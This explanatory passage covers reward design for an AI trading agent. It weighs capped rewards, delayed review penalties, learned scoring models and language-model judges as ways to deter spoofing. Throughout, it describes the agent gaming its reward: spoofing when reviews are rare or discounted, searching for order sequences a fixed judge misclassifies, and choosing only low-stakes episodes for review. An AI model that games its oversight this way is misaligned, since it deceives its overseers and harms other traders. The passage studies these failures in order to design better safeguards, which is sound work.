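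According to contract theory, when only part of a job is measurable, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, which is why a fixed salary may suit teachers better than pay based on test scores. For a trading agent, profit is the part that is easy to measure. If the designer caps the reward for each episode at 4 dollars, an agent stuck with 1,000 shares gains only 14 dollars by spoofing, because its reward rises from −10 to 4 instead of to 40. A penalty of 15 dollars would then deter it, compared with more than 50 without the cap. However, the cap also leaves an honest agent with no reason to earn more than 4 dollars.

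Another result is that when a contract can't specify the right decisions, it may be best to sell the business to the person who makes them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for an AI system is a reward that reflects everything the firm cares about, including bad publicity. This is risky for a trading agent, because a share in the firm's total profit would also reward it for moving the benchmarks used to settle the firm's other contracts.

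### Penalties after a later review

A developer can have reviewers judge the agent's past trading under a broad standard, such as "do not mislead other traders about demand", and penalise whatever they condemn. But discounting can make a late penalty negligible. Suppose the agent acts once a second and has a discount factor of 0.9999 per step. A million-dollar penalty that arrives five trading days later, after 117,000 steps, counts as only about 8 dollars when the agent decides whether to post decoy orders.

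The developer can avoid this by saving every episode, changing its recorded reward when the verdict arrives, and training the agent again. But that doesn't help with episodes that nobody reviews. If reviewers check 1 per cent of episodes at random and recognise 80 per cent of the spoofs in them, they penalise one spoof in 125. If the agent gains 50 dollars from each spoof, the penalty has to exceed 6,250 dollars to make spoofing unprofitable on average. Even then, there is a 45 per cent chance that the agent's first 100 spoofs all go unpenalised, and by that time it may have learned to spoof.

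The usual remedy is to train a second model to predict the reviewers' verdicts and use it to score every episode. This solves the problem of rarity, but it turns the standard back into a rule, because a fixed model's score for every sequence the agent might try is also fixed, even though nobody has written those scores down. The agent can search for sequences that the model wrongly scores as acceptable, just as it would search for gaps in a written ban. To keep some of the benefit of a standard, reviewers have to keep judging new episodes from the current agent, and the developer has to update the scoring model with their verdicts.

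### Language models as judges

A language model could instead compare each sequence of orders with a written policy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes proponents who think such models are already "good enough" for judges to consider using them in real cases. But these proponents mean help with interpreting legal texts, where nobody can try a million arguments to find one the model accepts. A trading agent could try that many sequences of orders during training.

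The evidence on consistency is fairly encouraging. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy, which had influenced the judges, did not. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* calls strict rule-following formalist and a willingness to consider fairness or sympathy realist.

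In a related experiment, a GPT model followed the law consistently under both a rule and a standard. Human judges made mistakes under both, though they seemed to do somewhat better under the rule.

A formalist judge would give identical sequences the same penalty, which makes learning easier. But it might approve a new scheme that the policy's wording doesn't quite cover, and such schemes are the main reason for wanting a standard. These experiments also concern legal arguments rather than order data. In the ReguSim tests described earlier, three current language models recognised pump and dumps in trading records less accurately than a simple statistical model did.

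A consistent answer may also hide disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word has several reasonable meanings, and the model's answer can present one of them as fact. A model deciding whether demand was "legitimate" could do the same, even though courts and economists disagree on that question.

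*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested two ways to make models apply written rules more consistently. One gave the model instructions for interpreting the rules, based on the principles courts use to read statutes. The other repeatedly rewrote the rules to make them less ambiguous. The paper reports "initial promise" for both.

Asking the same model several times reduces only random errors. If it detects a spoof 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts will be right 94 per cent of the time. But all five verdicts will be wrong for any variant of spoofing that the model always misclassifies, and the agent can gain by finding such a variant.

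Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse instructions that would break certain laws. Such an agent could in principle apply a standard before it acts, without waiting for a reviewer. But this is a proposal, and it suits a language model, which can read the law, better than it suits a Q-learner. Even language models didn't always obey exact trading rules in the ReguSim tests.

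### Dividing the work in the worked example

The developer can use a hard constraint to block conduct that a program can identify before the agent places each order, and a reward penalty to discourage conduct that honest traders also need. Questions about the purpose of a trade can go to a reviewer.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Block | Trades between accounts with the same owner; trading above a cap in the final seconds while the agent has an auction order on the other side; public statements by the trading agent |
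| Charge for | Estimated artificial profit; price impact; cancelled shares, at a rate that market makers can afford |
| Review | Large orders that the agent cancels soon after a trade on the other side; orders that it expected to lose money on if they filled; unusually high profits; a random sample of everything else |

The five decoys in the worked example break none of the outright bans. At a charge of 0.02 cents per cancelled share, the decoys cost the agent 2 dollars. If the agent is also charged correctly for artificial profit and already holds the shares, it is better off selling at once than spoofing. But if the baseline price is estimated two cents too high, spoofing leaves it 18 dollars better off than selling at once, and only a review can change its choice.

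How large the penalty after a review must be depends on how the developer selects episodes for review. If reviewers see every sequence that fits the spoofing pattern and recognise 80 per cent of the real spoofs, a penalty above 22.50 dollars is enough. If they see only a random 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 2,250 dollars, and a mistaken verdict against an honest agent does 100 times as much damage. The developer should therefore use the random sample mainly to find schemes that the pattern misses.

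The agent should not choose which episodes to submit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider using a system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign that its aims match its designer's. They warn that a system could exploit this by asking only about decisions where it has little to lose.

People could review every alarm, but it would be expensive. The detector in the earlier example raised 10,098 alarms in a million sequences, and at 20 dollars each the reviews would cost about 200,000 dollars. A language model could assess the alarms first and pass on to people the cases where its verdicts differ, plus a sample of those where they agree.

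An honest agent that wanted 10,000 more shares, then sold and cancelled its order after bad news, would trigger the same review. A reviewer with access to the news feed and the agent's estimates of value could clear the agent and refund any charge for artificial profit. The agent would still pay the 2 dollars for its cancelled shares.
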